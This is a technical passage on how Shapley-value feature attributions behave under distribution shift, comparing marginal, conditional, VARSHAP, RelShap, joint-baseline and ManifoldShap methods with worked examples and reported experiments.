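For $f(x)=x_1x_2$ at $x=(1,1)$, with independent features that both have mean 0, each feature's attribution is 1/2. If only the mean of $x_2$ rises to 1, feature 1's attribution rises to 1 and feature 2's falls to 0, although the distribution of $x_1$ has not changed. The spread of the data can also matter. For $f(x)=x_1^2$ at $x_1=1$ with a reference mean of 0, the attribution is 1 minus the variance of $x_1$, so doubling the standard deviation from 1 to 2 lowers the attribution from 0 to −3.

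### When only the correlation changes

Conditional attributions can also change when every feature keeps its own distribution. Let both features in $f(x)=2x_1+x_2$ be standard normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let their correlation be $r$. If one feature equals 1, the expected value of the other is $r$. The coalitions then have the values

$$v(\emptyset)=0,\qquad v(\{1\})=2+r,\qquad v(\{2\})=1+2r,\qquad v(\{1,2\})=3.$$

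Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(2+r)+\tfrac12\bigl(3-(1+2r)\bigr)=2-\tfrac r2,$$

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12(1+2r)+\tfrac12\bigl(3-(2+r)\bigr)=1+\tfrac r2.$$

The conditional attributions are 1.6 and 1.4 when $r=0.8$, and 2.4 and 0.6 when $r=-0.8$. The marginal attributions are 2 and 1 in both cases. Each feature's conditional attribution equals its marginal attribution, plus half of the contribution it predicts from the other feature, minus half of its own contribution that the other feature predicts. When $r$ is positive, feature 2's conditional attribution is higher than its marginal one because feature 2 helps predict the feature with the larger coefficient.

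Checking for shift one feature at a time would miss this change, because each feature's mean and spread stay the same. Marginal Shapley attributions can also change. The marginal method ignores the dependence between known and unknown features, but it usually draws all the unknown features from the same row, which preserves the dependence among them. For $f(x)=x_1x_2$ with standard normal features that have correlation $r$, the base value is the average product, $r$, and both marginal attributions at $(1,1)$ equal $(1-r)/2$.

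### Attributions as comparisons with a group

These changes look less strange if an attribution describes how one case differs from a group of other cases. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, make this reading precise. They start with a single reference row $z$ and fill in every unknown feature from that row. The resulting attributions $\phi_i(x;z)$ explain the difference between two predictions, $f(x)-f(z)$. For a whole reference distribution $R$, the marginal attribution is the average of these one-to-one comparisons:

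$$\phi_i(x;R)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim R}\bigl[\phi_i(x;z)\bigr].$$

The conditional version doesn't fit this formula because the rows it uses depend on which features are known, so it doesn't compare the input with a single group.

Their main example is a company that hires movers. Each applicant has two yes-or-no features, being male and being a good lifter. In the applicant pool, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. One model recommends every man and no woman. For a man who lifts well, the marginal attributions are 0.10 for being male and 0 for lifting. If the reference distribution instead treats all four combinations as equally likely, the attribution for being male rises to 0.50.

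The rule is equally discriminatory in both cases. The attribution to this man's sex is 1 minus the share of men in the reference data, so it is small in the real pool, where most applicants are men. It would be 1 if he were compared only with women and 0 if he were compared only with men. An auditor who relied on the 0 would miss the discrimination.

A second model recommends only men who lift well. The model is symmetric in its two inputs, but the marginal attributions in the real pool are 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting. If the four combinations of feature values were equally likely, each feature would get 0.375. Merrick and Taly criticise the real-pool figures for giving too little credit to features whose values are common. Sundararajan and Najmi similarly objected to unequal credit for features with the same role. Janzing and colleagues' reply to Sundararajan and Najmi also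 applies here and fits the contrastive reading.

The averaging formula also gives a simple account of partial shifts. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the reference population gives way to new people with distribution $Q$, the new attribution is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\phi_i(x;R)+\varepsilon\,\phi_i(x;Q).$$

An analyst can therefore compute attributions separately against the old population and the newcomers to see how much of the change comes from the newcomers.

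### Training data or current data

After a shift, attributions computed against the training data and against current data use different baselines. Suppose a lender's linear model gives higher scores for higher incomes, and the average income was 40,000 in the training data but is 50,000 among current applicants. For an applicant who earns 45,000, income has a positive attribution against the training data and a negative one against current applicants. Both are correct, because 45,000 is above the training average and below the current one.

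Training data are the better reference set for checking how the model treats a case relative to the population on which its developers trained and tested it. A fixed reference set also suits comparisons over time, because any change in the attributions beyond sampling noise comes from the applicants or the model.

Current data make a better reference set when cases compete with one another. A hospital that can offer 50 extra appointments a week needs to know why a patient stands out among this week's patients, which last year's averages do little to explain. The drawback, as with average drift, is that when the reference set changes with the population, a shift may show up only in the base value and not in the attributions.

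Sometimes neither the training data nor the test data is a suitable reference. A rejected applicant who asks why others got the loan wants a comparison with approved applicants. Merrick and Taly first formulate the question, then choose reference cases to match it, and then calculate the attributions. They also warn against drawing every feature uniformly from its whole range, because many of the resulting cases may be extreme and irrelevant.

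A report of attributions should therefore state the value function, the reference population and its dates, the number of rows and how the analyst chose them, and the base value on its output scale. When the reference set changes, it would help to publish attributions for some inputs under both sets, using the same model. In the worked example, this would show $\phi_1$ falling from 2 to 0, and readers could see that the new reference set caused the whole change.

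### When the choice matters little

If the shift is small, the choice of reference data may hardly matter. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) proposes a method that keeps the substitute values consistent with a database's rules. The paper argues that using the training data rather than the full dataset as the reference has a negligible effect when the two have similar distributions. It does not test this claim, and it excludes large shifts.

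The linear formula supports them in the ordinary case, where the data are split at random. They split German Credit, one of their datasets, this way into 800 training rows and 200 test rows. Adding the test rows to the reference set moves a feature's mean by a fifth of the difference between the test and training means. With a random split, that movement has a standard deviation of about $0.016\sigma_i$, where $\sigma_i$ is the feature's standard deviation, so the attribution typically moves by about $0.016|\beta_i|\sigma_i$. If the test rows came from a later year in which the mean had risen by one standard deviation, adding them would move the attribution by $0.2|\beta_i|\sigma_i$, roughly twelve times as much.

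Lee and colleagues also cite *Fool SHAP* (Laberge and colleagues, 2022), which found that a manipulated reference sample can substantially distort SHAP explanations. In the hiring model, a company could easily hide its preference for men by explaining each man it hires against other men, which would make the attribution to sex exactly 0.

### How many reference rows?

Even when the reference rows come from the right population, a small sample of them can give the wrong comparison. The marginal attribution is an average over these rows, so Merrick and Taly can compute a confidence interval for it.

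As calculated earlier for linear models, samples of 100 rows are too noisy to detect a rise of 0.1 standard deviations in a reference mean. Each of the two samples needs about 800 rows for the resulting change in the attribution to reach twice its standard error.

The main reason for using as few as 100 reference rows is computing time. In the RelShap experiments, KernelSHAP took about 60 seconds to explain one prediction on an employee-access dataset with 26,215 reference rows, and 0.8 seconds on German Credit with 800. Both runs used XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees. Lee and colleagues also varied the number of reference rows, but they did so to measure running time, so their results don't establish how many rows are enough for stable attributions.

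Adding rows reduces only the random error. A million records of last year's applicants give a very precise comparison with those applicants, but they don't help someone who wants a comparison with this year's applicants.

### Intervals for an uncertain distribution

An analyst who is unsure which reference distribution is right can compute the range of attributions across the plausible ones. Suppose the mean $\mu_1$ of $x_1$ could lie anywhere between −0.2 and 0.3. Since $\phi_1=2(1-\mu_1)$ falls steadily as the mean rises, the attribution lies between 1.4 (at $\mu_1=0.3$) and 2.4 (at $\mu_1=-0.2$). This interval is twice as wide as the range of means because $\mu_1$ is multiplied by 2.

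Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024), in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, extend this idea to classifiers whose features and output are all 0 or 1. They assume a product distribution, so the features are independent and each feature $i$ equals 1 with its own probability $p_i$. Each $p_i$ may lie anywhere in an interval $[a_i,b_i]$. Together, the intervals form a box of possible distributions, and the attribution is a function over that box.

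One of their examples has three features, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and a classifier that accepts an input if at most one of them is 1. For the input $(0,0,0)$, the attribution of $z$ is

$$\phi_z=\tfrac16\,p_z\,(3p_x+3p_y-4p_xp_y).$$

With $p_x=p_y=1/2$ and $p_z=3/4$, feature $z$ gets an attribution of 0.25 and the other two get about 0.19 each. If $p_z$ falls to 1/4, $z$ gets about 0.08 and the others about 0.15 each. Feature $z$ drops from first to last, although the input and the classifier are the same. Observing $z=0$ is more informative when most cases have $z=1$, because knowing that $z=0$ then rules out more of the cases that the classifier would reject.

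The formula has no squares or higher powers of any probability, and Cifuentes and colleagues prove that this holds for every such classifier. If all the probabilities but one stay fixed, the attribution is a linear function of the remaining one, so moving that probability to one end of its interval never lowers the attribution. Repeating this for each feature leads to a corner of the box, so the maximum is at a corner and, by the same reasoning, so is the minimum.

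This makes the search finite, but it may still be impractical. A box for 8 features has 256 corners, while one for 30 has about a billion. Cifuentes and colleagues prove that deciding whether an attribution can reach a given value is NP-complete even for decision trees, which means that a proposed answer can be checked quickly but nobody knows an efficient general method of finding one. Computing ordinary SHAP values for a decision tree under a single product distribution takes polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from searching over distributions.

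The proof encodes vertex cover, the known hard problem of deciding whether some set of at most $k$ points in a network touches every link. Each corner of the box represents a set of points, and the tree penalises the attribution for every link the set misses and every extra point it contains. The attribution can reach the chosen value only if such a cover exists. Similar arguments show it is also hard to decide whether an attribution can be positive under one distribution in the box and negative under another, or whether one feature always outranks another.

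Cifuentes and colleagues tried the method on California Housing, a dataset of 20,640 entries with eight features. They coded each numerical feature as 0 if it was below average and 1 if it was above, and coded location as inland or not. A decision tree then predicted whether house values were above average, with 80% accuracy. To build each box, they drew five samples of a given size and set each feature's interval to the median proportion of ones, plus or minus the standard deviation of the five proportions.

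For one entry, the order of the two leading features was uncertain with samples of 0.4% of the data, or about 80 rows. Closeness to the ocean usually ranked first, but income ranked first at 4 of the 256 corners. With samples of 6.4%, or about 1,300 rows, the intervals no longer overlapped and closeness to the ocean always ranked first.

Results for 20 randomly chosen entries were less reassuring. Even with samples of 6.4%, the top-three ranking for four of them depended on which distribution was chosen from the box. At 12.8%, or about 2,600 rows per sample, the full ranking still depended on that choice for ten of the 20.

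Two features can have overlapping intervals and still never swap places. In the box built from samples of 0.4%, the interval for housing age overlapped those for longitude, latitude and population, yet housing age never ranked below any of them at a corner. This is possible because the attributions depend on the same probabilities and can rise and fall together. Comparing two features properly requires computing the difference between their attributions at every corner, which works because the difference is also linear in each probability.

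The experiment measures uncertainty from limited sampling, but the same calculation would work for an expected shift if the analyst chose intervals wide enough to include it. The calculation assumes that features are independent, which is hard to defend for housing data because longitude and latitude are correlated. The box also has no stated probability of containing the true distribution, and each corner requires every proportion to be at an end of its interval at once. The resulting attribution intervals are best read as worst cases under the chosen assumptions. They are still more informative than a single attribution, at least when there are few enough features to check every corner.

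### A change in a distant group

So far, only the data have changed. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder case, in which a model changes for one group and the attributions change for someone in another. It creates three groups of patients with 1,000, 5,000 and 5,000 members. In the first dataset, everyone's outcome is $Y=X_1+0.2X_2$. In the second, one of the large groups follows a different formula, which includes the product of the two features. The paper explains the prediction at $(0,0)$, the centre of the small group, where the formula is the same in both datasets.

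SHAP gave both features positive attributions in the first dataset. In the second, the attribution of $X_1$ increased and that of $X_2$ became negative. The same pattern appeared with trained neural networks and with models that computed the correct formulas. The formula models had identical outputs immediately around $(0,0)$ in both datasets, so training error can't explain the difference.

Gajewski and colleagues call this an inherent flaw in SHAP. They describe the change as a shift in the global data distribution, but the relation between inputs and outcomes changed for one group, and the model changed with it. The case shows that an attribution at one point depends on the model's behaviour at every point where the calculation evaluates it. Because the model changed, the case doesn't show what happens under covariate shift with a fixed model.

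On the contrastive reading, the change at $(0,0)$ is reasonable. The altered group makes up 45% of the patients, and their predictions are part of the average that SHAP compares this patient with. By efficiency, if that average changes and the patient's own prediction doesn't, the sum of the attributions has to change. A doctor who asks why this patient's predicted risk differs from the average needs an answer that uses the new average.

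SHAP is the wrong method for a doctor who wants to know how the prediction would respond to a small change in the patient's measurements. In the example $f(x)=2x_1+x_2$, raising $x_1$ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2 whatever the reference data, even when the reference mean is 1 and the SHAP attribution is 0.

VARSHAP, Gajewski and colleagues' alternative, comes closer to answering this local question. It draws the unknown features from a normal distribution centred on the explained input and uses the variance of the model's output as the value function. A feature gets a large attribution if fixing it removes much of that variance. For a linear model with independent perturbations, the size of the attribution is $\alpha\beta_i^2\sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the feature's variance in the training data and $\alpha$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. In the running example with both variances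 equal to 1, the two attributions have sizes $4\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and changing the reference mean does not affect them.

VARSHAP and LIME, an older method that fits a simple model around the input, were both more consistent than SHAP at $(0,0)$. But VARSHAP is not fully resilient to global shifts, because $\sigma_i$ still comes from the training data. If the standard deviation of $x_1$ doubles, the attribution of $x_1$ rises from $4\alpha$ to $16\alpha$. Keeping the old $\sigma_1$ would prevent this. Unlike SHAP's attributions, VARSHAP's don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, because variance has no direction. For a linear model, they are also the same for every input.

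Gajewski and colleagues also ranked the methods on nine measures of explanation quality, using data on handwritten digits, wine and Parkinson's disease. VARSHAP's average rank across all tests (lower is better) was between 3.39 and 3.64, depending on its settings. KernelSHAP's average rank was 3.74 when its reference was a sample of the data and 4.86 when it was all zeros.

That comparison depends on how the test replaces deleted features. In tests that replaced them with uniformly drawn values, KernelSHAP did much better with the data sample as its reference than with zeros. On one correlation test, its average rank was 2.13 with the data sample and 5.63 with zeros. When the same test used a fixed "black" value instead, the data sample did worse, at 6.63 against 3.75 for zeros. A test that deletes features has its own reference values and seems to favour explanations that use similar ones.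 Researchers therefore can't use such a test to choose the right reference without first deciding what question the attributions should answer.

### Changes that affect nobody in the reference group

The contrastive reading justifies a change in attributions when the comparison group's predictions change, but not when the model changes only on inputs that can't occur. Such inputs can affect attributions because the marginal value function can combine features in impossible ways, a problem RelShap addresses.

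Lee and colleagues describe a loan dataset in which age determines life stage, so a 35-year-old is always "middle" and a 63-year-old is always "older". When age is known and life stage is not, KernelSHAP may fill in "older" for a 35-year-old, while RelShap fills in "middle". For one rejected applicant, switching from KernelSHAP to RelShap changed the attribution of life stage from 0.23 to exactly 0 and made age the leading feature. Both calculations used the same model and included all reference rows.

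Suppose $X_1$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8, and $X_2$ is half of $X_1$, rounded up. The means are 4.5 and 2.5. For the linear model $f(x)=x_1+x_2$ at $(8,4)$, the marginal attributions are 3.5 and 1.5. If the calculation fills in $X_2$ from $X_1$ whenever $X_1$ is known, they become 4.25 and 0.75, because half of the credit for $X_2$ moves to $X_1$, which determines $X_2$. The reference mean of $X_2$ then affects both attributions, so a shift in one feature can change the attribution of another even in a linear model.

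To test the method, Lee and colleagues built a model whose output for every possible applicant depends only on whether age is above 50. They then added a term for impossible combinations of age and life stage and gradually increased its size. No real applicant's prediction changed, so neither did the base value. KernelSHAP, which violated the age rule in 31.8% of coalitions, shifted more credit to life stage as the term grew, while RelShap always gave the larger attribution to age. RelShap was bound to do well in this test because the added term affects only inputs that break the rule it enforces. In other settings, the rule may be wrong or may stop holding. If a bank redefines "older" from 60 to 65, a version of RelShap that learned the rule from old records would fill in life stages that don't match the current data.

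## What happens when the calculation queries inputs unlike the training data?

The marginal method combines values from the explained input with values from reference rows, and RelShap's experiment showed that the resulting attributions can depend on inputs nobody will ever submit. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives other examples, such as a bank client who is 20 years old and has 25 years of work experience. No training example resembles this client, so training does not constrain the model's output, but the marginal method still averages that output with the others. This is known as the off-manifold problem.

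Marginal calculations often combine values from different records into inputs unlike the training data. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real records from artificial ones and applied it to the inputs a marginal calculation would generate. It flagged 54% as out of distribution for a dataset of hourly bike rentals, and 45% for Census Income, where the model predicts whether an American adult earns over $50,000. Drawing each unknown feature independently, which also breaks the dependence among the unknown features, raised the figures to 76% and 69%. These shares depend on the classifier's cut-off, and the model being explained doesn't necessarily behave badly on an unusual input. Still, ordinary accuracy tests provide little information about how it handles these inputs.

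### Three models that agree on all the data

In the earlier example, the features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always match, so only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ occur. The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ all output 0 for $(0,0)$ and 1 for $(1,1)$, so no test on real data can distinguish them.

| Model | Marginal at (1,1) | Conditional at (1,1) | Output at (1,0) | Output at (0,1) |
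|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

To see where the marginal figures come from, write $a$ for the output at $(1,0)$ and $b$ for the output at $(0,1)$. Half of the reference rows are $(0,0)$ and half are $(1,1)$, so the marginal value function at $(1,1)$ gives

$$v(\emptyset)=\tfrac12,\qquad v(\{1\})=\tfrac12(1+a),\qquad v(\{2\})=\tfrac12(1+b),\qquad v(\{1,2\})=1,$$

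and the attributions are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac14(1+a-b),\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac14(1-a+b).$$

The data determine neither $a$ nor $b$. The conditional calculation never uses them, because $x_1=1$ exactly when $x_2=1$. It therefore gives $v(\{1\})=v(\{2\})=1$ and splits the credit equally for every model that fits the data.

Suppose a shift produces the input $(1,0)$. The model $x_1$ returns 1 and the other two return 0. The marginal attributions had already shown this difference between the models, but the conditional ones had not. The marginal attributions can be much larger when a model is more sensitive to the shift. The model $11x_1-10x_2$ also returns 0 and 1 on the two real inputs, but its marginal attributions at $(1,1)$ are 5.5 and −5, and it returns 11 at $(1,0)$. Its conditional attributions at $(1,1)$ are still 0.25 each.

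Marginal attributions don't reveal every difference between models, though. $a$ and $b$ appear in the formula only as $a-b$, so it gives the same result for $x_1x_2$ and $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$, which returns 1 if either feature is 1. Each feature gets an attribution of 0.25 at $(1,1)$ under both models, and the attributions also match at $(0,0)$. But at $(1,0)$ the first model returns 0 and the second returns 1.

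### The case for following the data

The earlier sections treated marginal and conditional values as answers to different questions. Some researchers think one of the two is simply right, and Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make the fullest case for conditional values in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*. They argue that a model's formula is partly arbitrary. If real data always satisfy some constraint, such as $x_1-x_2=0$, anyone can add a multiple of $x_1-x_2$ to the model without changing its predictions on real data. Marginal attributions change with each rewriting, as they did for $11x_1-10x_2$, while conditional attributions stay the same.

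This matters when two columns carry the same information. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the Census Income data included both hours and minutes worked per week. Marginal attributions and TreeSHAP assigned all the credit to hours and none to minutes. A reader could conclude that minutes worked are irrelevant to the prediction, even though the model had just used one of two equivalent columns.

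Querying a model on inputs unlike its training data matters more when one of the columns is sensitive. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on Census Income, then a second version whose output changes less when only the sex column changes. The two versions gave the same prediction for 98.5% of people and were equally accurate. The average marginal attribution of sex was zero for the second version, while the two versions had similar conditional attributions. If other columns reveal a person's sex, a network can treat men and women as unequally as before without using the sex column. A developer can use a model's behaviour on inputs unlike the training data to mislead an auditor.

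Conditional attributions also have a clear meaning when the model is very good. Suppose $f(x)$ equals the true probability of the outcome, $p(y\mid x)$. Averaging it over the unknown features given the known ones yields

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[p(y\mid X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]=p(y\mid x_S),$$

so a feature earns credit according to how well it predicts the outcome. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data in which ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs predict whether someone has taken LSD. They trained a separate random forest for each of the 1,024 coalitions and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional attributions of a single forest trained on all ten features.

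One experiment tested explanations of outliers using 10,000 points with 20 features. For 99% of the points, all the features are noisy readings of one hidden value, 0 or 1. For the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard method for detecting outliers, classified every point correctly. A correct explanation of an outlier should rank those five features highest. Marginal attributions failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional attributions failed far less often.

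Splicing mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1, which creates new outliers and causes these errors. Frye and colleagues call this uncontrolled model behaviour, but the forest arguably flags such inputs correctly. The problem is that the marginal method then compares a real outlier with an average that includes many artificial ones.

### The case for following the model

Janzing and colleagues' causal argument, that an explanation should measure the effect of setting a program's inputs, becomes more pressing when the data shift. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, give an example in which the model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $x_2$ matches $x_1$ with probability $p$. When $x_2=1$, its conditional attribution is

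$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl(p-\tfrac12\bigr).$$

If $p$ is 0.9, the conditional attribution of $x_2$ is 0.2. If a shift lowers $p$ to 0.5, the attribution falls to 0, and at 0.1 it is −0.2. The model never uses $x_2$, so its marginal attribution is 0 throughout. Someone monitoring the conditional attributions could think that the model had started to use $x_2$ in the opposite direction.

Under covariate shift, conditional attributions can also become outdated as explanations of which features predict the outcome, even if the model is still correct. Although $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same, $p(y\mid x_S)$ averages over the features outside $S$, whose distribution given $x_S$ may have changed.

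Marginal attributions seem better for anticipating a shift. An engineer about to deploy $11x_1-10x_2$ needs to know that its coefficients are huge and opposing, and conditional attributions obscure this. I expect conditional attributions to be more useful for auditing decisions about people who resemble the training data, because it matters little how the model would treat combinations of features that no real person has. Marginal values also have a limitation when anticipating a shift, since they test the model only on combinations of values from existing rows, which may not resemble future inputs.

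### Learning the conditional expectation

Frye and colleagues developed two estimators of the conditional value function. The generative estimator fills in the missing features with plausible values given the known ones, while the supervised estimator predicts the model's average output directly.

The generative estimator uses a variational autoencoder. In this kind of neural network, an encoder turns a full row $x$ into a distribution over short codes $z$, and a decoder turns a code back into a row. Frye and colleagues add a masked encoder, $r(z\mid x_S)$, which receives only the known features and learns to match the distribution that the full encoder would give. To estimate $v(S)$, the program draws a code from the masked encoder, decodes it into a complete row $x'$, runs the model on that row, and repeats this many times:

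$$\hat v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim r(z\mid x_S)}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(x'\mid z)}\bigl[f(x')\bigr].$$

The supervised estimator trains a surrogate network $g$. The surrogate receives a row whose unknown features have been replaced by −1, a value that never occurs in the data, and it has to predict the model's output for the full row. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\bigl[(f(x)-g(x_S))^2\bigr],$$

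with coalitions drawn according to their Shapley weights. The best prediction under squared error is the mean, so with enough data and a flexible enough network, $g(x_S)$ approaches $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$. One generative estimator can serve every model trained on the same data, whereas each model needs its own surrogate.

Frye and colleagues used the same squared error to compare the methods on test data:

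| Dataset | Marginal splicing | Generative | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census Income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| MNIST digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

An error of zero is impossible because the known features don't fully determine the prediction. On the drug data, which has enough exact matches to calculate the conditional expectation directly, the lowest achievable error is 0.0436, so the supervised estimator is nearly optimal there. It was also more stable over ten training runs and needed about a tenth as many model evaluations. Because the conditional expectation minimises this error by definition, the table shows which estimator approximates it best, but not whether conditional values are the right target.

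Exact conditional Shapley values keep efficiency and linearity. They lose the null-player property with respect to the model, since a feature the model doesn't use can get credit. They guarantee equal credit for features that are interchangeable in the model only if the data distribution is symmetric in those features too. The estimators can also violate efficiency because the surrogate may not return exactly $f(x)$ when every feature is visible, so the software has to insert the true prediction for the full coalition.

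Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, found problems with both estimators. When they trained the generative estimator on small colour photographs, its completions changed parts of the image that were supposed to stay fixed, such as the colour of a bird. For the supervised estimator, they proved that the surrogate with the lowest possible training error averages over exact matches in the training data. It therefore has the same flaw as exact matching, which gives every feature equal credit when the input's values are unique.

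One example uses the model $f(x)=10x_1-10x_2$, a third feature that the model ignores, and the input $(3,-3,10)$. All three features are independent and standard normal, so the value 10 is so extreme that no other record comes near it. Even with 100,000 records, a supervised estimator built on nearest neighbours gave the irrelevant feature more credit than the average of the two relevant ones. Frye and colleagues chose their network's settings on held-out data, which should discourage it from memorising individual records, so the theorem describes a worst case. But rare values remain a problem in practice. Zhao and colleagues added a pure noise feature centred on 0 in 99.9% of records and on 10 in the rest. A surrogate trained on the full training set still gave the noise high importance when its value came from the rare group.

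That result is worrying for anyone explaining shifted data, because a shift can make rare values common. The main experiments in these papers fit and use the estimators on the same distribution, so they don't show what an old estimator does after a shift. For example, a conditional estimator fitted before the shift for the model $x_1$ in the three-model example still infers $x_1=0$ from $x_2=0$ at $(1,0)$, so it sets $v(\{2\})=0$. The attributions are then 0.75 and −0.25. If all four combinations have become equally likely, the correct conditional attributions are 0.5 and 0. The old estimator gives $x_2$ a negative attribution because of a correlation that no longer exists, even though the prediction doesn't depend on $x_2$.

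### Weighting inputs by their density

Yeh and colleagues tried to satisfy both sides by reducing the influence of unrealistic inputs instead of avoiding them. Their joint baseline value function takes a single baseline input $x'$, such as the average row, and multiplies the model's output by the density of the spliced input:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S,x'_{\bar S}).$$

A splice that almost never occurs has a density near zero, so the model's output there hardly counts.

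To estimate the density, Yeh and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish real inputs from spliced ones. If $c(x)$ is its estimated probability that $x$ is real, then $p(x)$ is proportional to $c(x)/(1-c(x))$. Training this classifier for a 50-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for a surrogate network. In their Census Income experiment, they restrict $c(x)$ to between 0.01 and 0.99, so even an impossible input keeps a weight of about 0.01.

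This is provably the only value function with a certain set of properties. It is linear in both the model and the density. Features get equal credit if they are interchangeable in the model, the density, the input and the baseline, and a feature gets no credit if neither the model nor the density depends on it. The value function is also robust, which is the property that motivates the method. If two models differ by at most $\varepsilon/p(x)$ at every input, their values for any coalition differ by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. Conditional values lack this property because they divide by the density of the known features. When the known values are rare, every completion is rare too, and the model's behaviour on those rare inputs determines the result.

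Efficiency holds only in an altered form. The attributions add up to

$$f(x)p(x)-f(x')p(x'),$$

which isn't the difference between two predictions. This is a serious cost. Taufiq and colleagues give the example $f(x)=\exp(x_1^2/2)$ with two independent standard normal features. The density is proportional to $\exp(-(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2)$, so multiplying the two cancels $x_1$ completely. The method, averaged over random baselines, then gives all the credit to $x_2$, which the model doesn't use, and none to $x_1$, which alone determines the output.

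In their main experiment, Yeh and colleagues compared two income models that made the same prediction for over 99% of test cases but responded differently to sex on inputs unlike the data. From one model to the other, the average attribution of sex became negative under the usual baseline method and fell by more than half under a sampled conditional estimate, but fell only slightly under the joint baseline method, as their theorem predicts.

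Yeh and colleagues' joint baseline method had mixed results on ImageNet. They deleted the most important pixels and measured the area under the resulting curve, where lower is better. For the product $f(x)p(x)$, the joint baseline method scored 0.207, compared with 0.27 for the ordinary baseline method and 0.348 for the supervised conditional estimator. For the model's output alone, the ordinary baseline method scored best at 0.504, compared with 0.549 for the joint method and 0.556 for the supervised estimator. The joint method seems to be good at explaining $f(x)p(x)$, as it was designed to do, but that product is not quite the model's prediction.

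In the three-model example with baseline $(0,0)$, the training density is 1/2 at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and zero elsewhere. At $(1,1)$, all three models get attributions of 0.25 and 0.25, so this method, like the conditional one, does not show that the models differ. After a shift, the user most needs an explanation at inputs such as $(1,0)$, but every coalition there has the value 0, so both features get an attribution of 0 whether the model returns 0, 1 or 11.

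Refitting the density creates a different problem, because it can change the sum of the attributions even when the model, input, baseline and prediction stay the same. If all four combinations become equally likely, the density at $(1,1)$ falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and the attributions for the model $x_1$ add up to 0.25 instead of 0.5.

### Discarding unrealistic splices

ManifoldShap, the method of Taufiq and colleagues, stays closer to the marginal approach. It requires a region $\mathcal Z$ of realistic inputs. In the simplest setting, the program splices the explained input with reference rows as usual, throws away the results that fall outside $\mathcal Z$, and averages the model's output over the rest:

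$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid (x_S,X_{\bar S})\in\mathcal Z\bigr].$$

The region might contain all inputs whose density is above a chosen threshold, or be the smallest region that holds a given share of the data, such as 99%. A larger region brings the Shapley values closer to ordinary marginal Shapley values.

The attributions satisfy linearity and efficiency, with the average prediction inside $\mathcal Z$ as the base value. An unused feature is guaranteed zero attribution only if $\mathcal Z$ restricts each feature separately and the restriction on that feature excludes no data, which is rarely the case when features are correlated. Two features get equal credit if swapping them leaves the model, the data distribution and $\mathcal Z$ unchanged. The benefit of restricting to $\mathcal Z$ is that changing the model outside it has no effect on the attributions. Taufiq and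 colleagues prove that, among value functions that average the model's output and have this kind of robustness, theirs uses the distribution closest to the one obtained by setting the known features by hand.

One experiment used two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.85. The true model's output was $x_1$, and an altered version added $5x_2$ only outside a region estimated to contain 99.9% of the data. The table shows how often, across 500 inputs, each method wrongly ranked feature 2 as the most important.

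| Method | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0% | over 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

Conditional attributions ranked feature 2 first for more than 30% of the inputs even with the original model. By this measure, ManifoldShap is a good compromise because it is slightly less accurate on the original model but much more robust to the alteration. But the researchers treat the marginal values of the true model as the correct answer, which disadvantages conditional values. Frye and colleagues' comparison favoured conditional values instead, because it used an error that they minimise.

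In a separate experiment on sensitivity to the feature distribution, Taufiq and colleagues kept the model fixed at $f(x)=x_1$ and varied the correlation $\rho$ between two standard normal features. The exact conditional attribution of the unused feature, $x_2$, is $\rho x_2/2$, so its standard deviation grows from 0 with no correlation to about 0.43 at $\rho=0.85$ and nearly 0.5 at $\rho=0.99$. The marginal attribution of $x_2$ is always 0. As the correlation rose, ManifoldShap's values for $x_2$ stayed much closer to 0 than the conditional values did, but at $\rho=0.99$ ManifoldShap and the conditional method gave very similar results.

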